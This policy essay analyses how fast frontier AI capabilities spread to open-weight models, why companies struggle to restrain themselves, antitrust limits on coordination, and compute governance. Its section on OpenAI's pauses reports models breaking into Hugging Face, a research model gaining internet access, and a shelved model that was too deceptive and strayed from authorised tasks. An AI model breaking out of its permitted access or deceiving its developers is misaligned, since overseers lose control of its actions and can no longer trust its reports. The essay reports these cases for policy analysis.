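Suppose that training a model to some fixed level of performance costs C0 today, and that this cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years it will be:

cost after t years = C0 / r^t

If C0 is $100 million and *r* is 3, the cost falls to about $11 million after two years and $1.2 million after four.

Two older cases suggest that 3 is a reasonable value. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

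Tadepalli uses one estimate that the compute recent language models need for a fixed performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year. Multiplying this by about 1.3 for hardware gives an *r* of 3.5, so the $100 million model would cost about $8.2 million after two years and $670,000 after four. These figures are rough. Tadepalli notes that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude, and the formula compounds any error. The cost after four years would be $6.3 million with an *r* of 2 and $10,000 with an *r* of 10.

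Larger figures also circulate, but they are usually for the price of running a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated what each model cost to run through standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. Among models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a job that cost $1,000 would cost between $10 and $40 two years later. On a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Part of the fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. After removing both effects, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a 3-fold fall a year to better algorithms.

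Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. The best available capability therefore became more expensive, even though the price of any given level of capability was falling fast.

### Why both sides cite the same trend

Pilz and colleagues separate two consequences of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given level of capability. The *performance effect* is that each developer, including the richest, can reach a higher level for the same money.

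They illustrate this with three kinds of actor: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small research groups. Suppose these spend $100 million, $10 million and $1 million on a training run, and that costs fall 3.5-fold a year. When the large investor first reaches some capability X, the company has to wait until X costs $10 million. The wait is:

lag in years = ln(C0 / budget) / ln(r)

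where ln is the natural logarithm. For the company this comes to 1.8 years, and for the individual 3.7. But by the time the company has X, the investor has had 1.8 years of the same improvements and has moved on to some capability Y. If budgets stay the same and everyone has the same algorithms, the company is always 1.8 years behind. It never catches up and never falls further back.

People who think regulation is futile cite the access effect. They argue that in two years a moderately funded company will be able to build whatever a government restricts today, and in four years a hobbyist will too. People who favour regulation cite the performance effect, which means that new dangers will appear first at a few rich companies, where inspectors can look for them. The two claims are compatible, and Heim and Pilz accept both in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation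 of Dangerous Capabilities*. They recommend overseeing the largest investors closely and having governments prepare for dangerous capabilities to become widely available. They call the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability the critical period.

Faster progress also helps the sceptics' case, because under the formula it shortens the critical period even if the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in spending. If *r* is 10 instead of 3.5, the company's lag shrinks from 1.8 years to one.

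Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their simple picture leaves out several factors. Large investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else and keep some of their improvements secret, which lengthens the lag. Open-weight releases shorten it drastically, because the recipient doesn't have to train anything. The leader's advantage can also stop mattering when performance on a task has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have achieved almost nothing more since then. Some harms may have a similar ceiling. If a certain level of skill is enough to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, the leading company's far more skilled model reduces the danger only if it can help with the defence.

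Some dangerous models don't need much compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues note that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. The cost of training such a tool would hardly delay its spread, even at first.

### How far behind the open models are

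The diffusion lag is easier to observe than training costs, because anyone can test an open-weight model and compare it with earlier closed models. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it measured how long open models had taken to reach each score that a closed model had reached first. The average since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Individual cases varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1 matched the best closed model for a time.

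Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a somewhat different procedure. For each day since 1 January, its analysts took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Four months is within the margin of error of the earlier estimate, so this is weak evidence that the lag had grown.

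Governments have concentrated on cyber capabilities. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, after the US government had begun restricting some American models. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the tasks as the best closed models of four months before. AISI also tested models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into step by step. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It considers the ranges weaker evidence because it used only a few.

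The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's cyber capabilities level with those of a closed model from February 2026 and its overall capabilities level with those of one from December 2025, lags of about four and six months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured models by how long a human would need for the tasks they could complete, and found a lag of 5.7 months.

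AISI warned in July that its figures were not a forecast of whether open models would match the large jump in cyber skill that closed models had made in April. By autumn they had at least come close. Writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, could build complete attacks on its own. This was about five months after Anthropic had announced the first model able to do so, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning about open competitors, but Epoch AI found a similar but slightly longer gap. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 in October was level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's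 newest model, whose weights came out in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three new cyber ranges.

The shortest recently measured lag between closed and open-weight models is in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the first closed model with the same score when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

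| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average for January to May | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability; cyber | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability, on the day of release | 2 months |
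| AISI | December 2026 | Cyber, three new ranges | About 5 months |

### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary partly because they depend on what counts as catching up. In its May study, Epoch AI treated an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better, and found a lag of four months. When its analysts required the open model to score higher, the same data gave a lag of six months.

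The lag also depends on the date it is measured. It is shortest on the day a strong open model is released, then grows by a day each day until a better one appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open model had replaced it. Epoch AI's May figure is an average over time, so it should be longer than a figure for release day.

The choice of test makes a larger difference. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in the training data. A developer can also train its model on tasks that closely resemble the questions. In 2026 independent analysts compared when closed and open models first reached a series of scores on each of 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests, whose makers keep the questions secret.

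CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 91 percent on a public test of graduate-level science. On a private test CAISI wrote, of translating programs between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. Z.ai had advertised GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test. Leaked questions are only one possible explanation. The private test was also harder, and a test can no longer distinguish between good models when they all score above 90 percent.

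The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faulty settings at those companies can lower the scores. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. Even so, Lambert and Epoch AI both suspect that open developers tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do, and the gap is probably closer to eight months than four for difficult work that no benchmark covers.

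All these studies measure the lag from the date a company releases or announces a model, although the company may have had it for months. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for this reason. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before release, and an open model matches it four months after that, the capability took seven months to spread. The calculation min(*d*, *L*) from the start of the argument should use that longer figure, because a developer deciding whether to hold a model back wants to know how long its rivals will take from that moment. It should also use the lag of the nearest rival, which may be another closed laboratory only weeks behind. The published lags therefore measure only how long the public waits for a comparable model it can download.

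### What spreads and what does not

Falling costs can explain only a small part of the speed, because the cost formula gives waits of years and the measured lags are a matter of months. At an *r* of 3.5, the cost of training falls by only about a third in four months. In Epoch AI's May data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scored 148 on its index, within the margin of error of the 150 scored by GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which is below even the European threshold, and that OpenAI used about eleven times as much for GPT-5. Algorithms that improve 2.7-fold a year would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 1.6 over that time. Distillation, cheap second-hand environments and training aimed at the benchmarks may explain the rest, or the estimate for GPT-5, which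 Epoch AI labels speculative, may be wrong.

Open-weight release is the fast way for AI capability to reach anyone other than a few well-funded companies. The strongest open models of 2026 came from a small group, chiefly Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek in China, with Amazon some months behind. If these companies stopped publishing their weights, then by the formula a group with $1 million to spend would have to wait years rather than months. At present, how AI spreads depends heavily on decisions that a handful of firms could make differently. This weakens the premise that AI spreads because of the nature of the technology, but it is less help to American or European legislators, because most of those firms are in China.

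The premise holds for a fixed level of capability once the weights are out. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier models from a year earlier or less. Open-weight models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

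The most advanced capabilities have mostly stayed with closed developers. Apart from the brief tie in 2024, no open model in these studies matched the best closed model at the time. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337.

The capacity to run models at scale spreads more slowly still, because it depends on chips and power stations. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity is doubling every nine months, so an actor that adds none soon has a much smaller share. Anyone may download a model with a trillion weights, but running a million copies of it takes data centers that few companies or states have.

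How strongly rapid diffusion counts against regulation depends on the harm. A criminal who wants to break into one company may need only the capabilities that frontier models had last spring and a few thousand dollars. A government that wants to automate its weapons research, or a laboratory that wants AI to design more advanced AI, needs the newest models and a great many chips. Rapid diffusion is therefore a strong objection to plans to keep existing cyber capabilities from criminals, but a much weaker objection to rules for the few organisations that can work at the frontier on a large scale.

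## Self-regulation: whether companies can hold themselves back

Only a few companies can do large-scale work at the frontier, so in principle they could restrain that work themselves. The premise about companies is that they cannot, because a company that holds back only loses its place to a rival. The events of 2026 are a partial test of this premise. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model it had planned to release, and six companies signed joint promises at the White House.

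### The race as a game

Suppose two companies, A and B, are each close to finishing a more capable model. Each can hold back for a few months of extra safety work or race to release. The table gives the payoffs for one round, with A's listed first, in invented units that combine profit with the company's own share of any disaster.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
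| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Employees of several leading laboratories described the same problem in their July 2026 statement, acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

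The result changes if the companies meet again and again. Suppose that each holds back for as long as the other does, and races in every round after the other has cheated. Let δ be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one. Holding back for good is worth 3/(1 − δ), while cheating is worth 5 once and 1 in each later round:

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ ≥ 1/2

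This assumes that B notices the cheating after one round. If B takes *k* rounds to notice, A collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/2. With a δ of 0.8, restraint survives if B notices within three rounds (0.8^3 is 0.51) but not if B takes four (0.41). Outsiders can see a release but not a training run, which is why Amodei makes evaluators inside each company the first item in his September plan and calls them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

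A company that expects the current round to settle the contest has a low δ and so little reason to protect future cooperation. If AI that helps build its own successor could give one company an unbeatable lead, companies would have the least reason to cooperate when restraint mattered most.

Penalties work even in a single round. A company gains 2 units by racing when its rival holds back, so an expected fine of more than 2 makes holding back the better choice. If the authorities catch one cheat in five, the fine has to exceed 10. New York's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is far less than what a frontier company could earn by releasing first.

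A large lead also makes it easier for a company to hold back, because it can pause for less time than its lead and still be first when it resumes. But if the nearest rival is only weeks behind, a pause short enough to keep the company ahead may be too short to achieve much.

The table may also overstate what a company gains by racing alone. If the company's model might escape its control, or cause an accident that turned the public against the whole industry, racing alone might be worth 2 instead of 5. Each company would then prefer to hold back if the other did, and would race only if it expected the other to race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies could hold back without the threat of penalties if each had good evidence that the other was holding back too.

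Much of the disagreement about self-regulation is about which of these two games the companies are playing. Their leaders' statements in September 2026 fit the assurance game better. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals did. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, so we can't infer from this how either company would behave if restraint meant losing first place.

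### Safety frameworks and their competitor clauses

Most frontier companies have written their promises into a safety framework. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025.

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous capability, sets a threshold, tests its models against it, and lists the safeguards it must have in place before it goes further. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give people with only basic training real help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model.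 A model counts as "Critical" if it could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place while the model is still in development.

The company writes these rules and can amend them, runs the tests and judges the results. In May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model was about to trigger, so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The change may have had good technical reasons, but a company can hardly be a neutral judge of a rule that could delay its own launch.

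Several frameworks also let the company relax its rules if others do not follow similar ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must remain more protective than the rival. A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy contained a similar clause and promised that the company would press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause.

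Anthropic went further in version 3 of its policy, from February 2026, by dropping its promise to stop training a model if the required safeguards were not ready. The new text separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises regular reports on risk, and says it will delay development if it believes both that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic, which was founded on caution, now includes the premise about rivals in its own policy, arguing that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace.

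OpenAI has since moved its rules in the other direction. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite them. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described new "safety cases", which are written arguments from evidence that a model is safe enough. It also described a review when a model moves from research to staff use, and another when it moves to release.

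A competitor clause lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. This is not necessarily a loophole, because in a repeated game the threat to stop cooperating deters cheating. But the threat works only if carrying it out hurts the cheater, and a careless developer loses nothing when OpenAI lowers its safeguards. The clause therefore mainly protects the company that invokes it. If every careful company had one, a single careless rival could lead them all to lower their safeguards to just above its own level.

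### Studies of whether companies keep their promises

The most direct study is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the Biden administration, on matters such as outside testing, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers broke the promises down into a detailed scoring sheet and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average was just over 50 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

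A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, so some of the eleven may protect their weights well. The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Disclosure still matters, because in the repeated game a promise that rivals cannot check does little to reassure them.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Lily Stelling and co-authors, scored the promises in twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries where failures can kill people. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. Hardly any of the frameworks specified a capability level at which the company would pause development, which is the promise that would matter most in a race. For its December 2025 AI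 Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies. The highest grade, a C+, went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Some lapses are obvious without formal scoring. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but took several weeks to publish a safety report on it. Elon Musk's xAI finished its safety framework about three months after its own deadline of May 2025. Neither company seems to have faced any consequence beyond criticism.

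### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. After a research model then gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During that second pause it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was too deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms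 have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

These were real acts of restraint that no law required, but they were short. The second pause lasted eleven days, and the first affected only part of the company's training. OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers probably waited only weeks for a better model.

Rivals did not wait, and Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. Yet Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second that month, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI was still in the leading group. Customers had little reason to punish OpenAI, because a pause in training does not take away any product they already use. Some may have approved of the pause. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, taken from 17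 to 20 September, in which 55 percent of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good.

The premise is therefore false as it stands, because a company can hold back briefly and keep its competitive position. But OpenAI's conduct is not strong evidence about a longer or more expensive pause, because safety and commercial interest both favoured delay. A model that deceives its users and strays from its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and the company already had to account for a break-in. A harder test would be a model that worked well for paying customers and was dangerous mainly in the hands of criminals. Anthropic faced something like that in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders under Project Glasswing.

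OpenAI also acted only after something had gone wrong. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored staff worries about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House accord of 29 September 2026, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, was the second voluntary arrangement in two months. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the White House and the leading developers had agreed on a framework in August, following an executive order in June, and that smaller laboratories were unhappy that the government kept its rules private.

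Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had the idea for the September accord and circulated the draft, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan 2026). President Trump signed it with Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft came to the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. Amazon's absence from the signatories matters because the company makes the best American open-weight model. No Chinese developer took part.

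The text is one page long and contains four commitments, with no deadlines or penalties. Deadlines followed on 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets them out.

| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
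| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the auditors' reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline and do not have to publish what they find. According to the text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length, the auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". A more serious weakness is that the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a feeble set of controls was working as designed. A company also pays the accountants who audit its finances, but they apply public accounting standards that it did not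 write, and they can be sued for signing off on false accounts.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and talked of appointing about ten people to oversee it. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Two days later, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, published an open letter whose title fairly summarizes the problem, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

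The accord could still be useful. A board committee that has been warned in writing will find it harder to claim ignorance later. The accord also acknowledges that it may in time "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". But it changes little in the race game, because it gives each company only slightly better evidence about the others, does not penalize racing, and does not mention pace.

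### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement about pace would solve the companies' problem, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two bakeries that agree to bake less bread break the law even if they sincerely want to improve public health.

Under antitrust law, good intentions are a weak defence for companies that agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition is itself harmful. Courts are more tolerant of common safety standards that leave members free to compete, so AI companies would run much less legal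 risk by agreeing on how to test models than by agreeing on when to release them.

Amodei acknowledged the difficulty in his September essay, writing that the government need not take part in talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

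On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, leaving subscribers with less for their money. The suit seeks an injunction and triple damages on behalf of subscribers nationwide. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies entirely on public statements and press reports. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. It does not allege that the companies' fears about safety are fake.

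The case is weaker than it sounds. Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to point to facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar conduct. Executives' praise for the same essay on the same day does not clearly show an agreement. The laboratories' weeks of private work together may hurt the defendants more, depending on what they discussed.

Huamani reports that the plaintiffs object only to an agreement between companies to slow down, not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. If they are right about the law, a company may slow down alone, which puts it at a disadvantage in the race, but companies may not agree to slow down together, even though that would benefit all of them.

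The companies are unlikely to get an exemption soon. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, consider the request a ruse and propose another way to structure safety talks. Their suspicion is reasonable because an agreement that gives engineers time to test would also spare the companies an expensive contest, and outsiders could not easily tell which purpose it served.

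Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most of what they want. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. For example, companies can ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. That would probably be enough for sharing test results or incident reports. It is much less likely to cover a joint decision to train more slowly, which is the one thing companies in the race game can't do separately.

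### What companies need from the law

Companies acting alone can do the most about dangers that arise inside their own laboratories. OpenAI did not need a rival's consent to cut its frontier training off from the live internet, or to build a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. Such measures affect how a company develops a model, and the burden is small enough that a company can adopt them and still compete. A company can also delay a release by a few weeks, but it cannot keep a capability from the world for longer than its lead over its rivals. Judging by the frameworks, companies will not promise to try.

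Only a government can supply some of what is missing. Evaluators whom a company invites in can lose their access when they become inconvenient, unless a statute guarantees it. Amodei asks governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. His November essay adds principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Karpf distrusts such proposals because Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown does tend to preserve the existing order, which benefits whoever is ahead. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary. Anderljung and co-authors argued in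 2023, when Anthropic had no such lead to protect, that self-regulation would not be enough without government intervention.

State law has begun to attach penalties to breaking the companies' own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Under SB 53 the dispute could lead to a fine, whereas a year earlier it would have concerned only OpenAI's reputation.

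But a law that enforces whatever a company promises gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic removed its commitment to stop training less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The company cited competition, and nothing shows that the law played a part, but any company's lawyers would have noticed the risk of making a promise the law would enforce. Legislators can avoid this problem by setting minimum requirements themselves.

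Lawsuits over actual harm make carelessness expensive without any new statute. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and Duball reports that Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In the race game, expected damages reduce the payoff from racing just as a fine does. But they do so only when a victim can trace the harm to a particular company and that company can afford to pay for it, which excludes the worst cases.

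A statute that required the same tests and the same waiting period of every frontier developer would change companies' incentives more than any of these. No company would fall behind a domestic rival by complying, and the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying the same law is not an agreement between companies. The statute would also bind Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the accord, but not Z.ai, Moonshot or DeepSeek, so the lead over the Chinese developers would still limit how long the wait could usefully be.

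## Compute governance: control through chips and data centers

Chinese developers are beyond the reach of American statutes, but they need advanced chips too, and most of the firms that make those chips, or the machines used to produce them, are under the jurisdiction of the United States or its allies. Compute governance is an attempt to use that dependence to control AI development.

### Why chips are easier to control than models

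The standard version of the argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper has nineteen authors, some at OpenAI and others at universities and research institutes, and they disagree about which of its proposals would be wise.

The case for compute governance begins with what an AI developer needs: data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. Once a dataset or an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one customer is using its full capacity.

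AI chips have four properties that help a regulator. Large collections of them are detectable because they fill huge buildings that need heavy power and cooling equipment. Sastry and colleagues rate data, algorithms and finished AI models as hard to detect. Chips are also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are easy to count, and each type of chip has a known speed. Their supply chain is concentrated, with only one or two capable suppliers at some steps.

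Counting chips, unlike measuring uranium's enrichment, does not reveal what they are used for. Compute governance therefore suits dangers from a few very large general-purpose models, but does little about a small specialised model that could help someone design a virus.

Governments usually regulate how people use a product, but Sastry and colleagues argue for controlling the training of AI models because finished models are too hard to find, since a copy can be anywhere and needs relatively little hardware to run. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes thousands of chips working together for months, in buildings that somebody had to plan, pay for and connect to the grid.

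### From lithography machines to cloud providers

Chip makers print circuit patterns on silicon with light, a process called lithography. For the finest patterns they use extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that produce it. ASML's technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a rival is unlikely to appear quickly.

TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make chips that other companies design. In 2020 it had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia designs chips but does not manufacture them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, it had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors, the main kind of AI chip. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the chip from sitting idle, and only a few companies make this memory.

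Data-center owners link the finished chips into clusters, which they often rent out. In 2024, Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned most of the data centers outside China that could train large models.

Each link gives a government a different kind of control. Withholding lithography machines works slowly but lasts for years, because a country without them struggles to make competitive chips. Withholding chips takes effect sooner, but chips already exported remain usable. A cloud provider can cut off one customer in an afternoon without affecting the others. The United States has restricted sales of both chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022, but it did not write a general rule on rented access to chips until November 2026.

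### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

The simplest way to see who is building what is to use public information. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI converted this into the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s. (The H100 is a previous-generation Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit.) According to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Epoch AI works out how much power each type of Nvidia chip draws in a typical server, then weights the figures by the mix of chips Nvidia sold that year.

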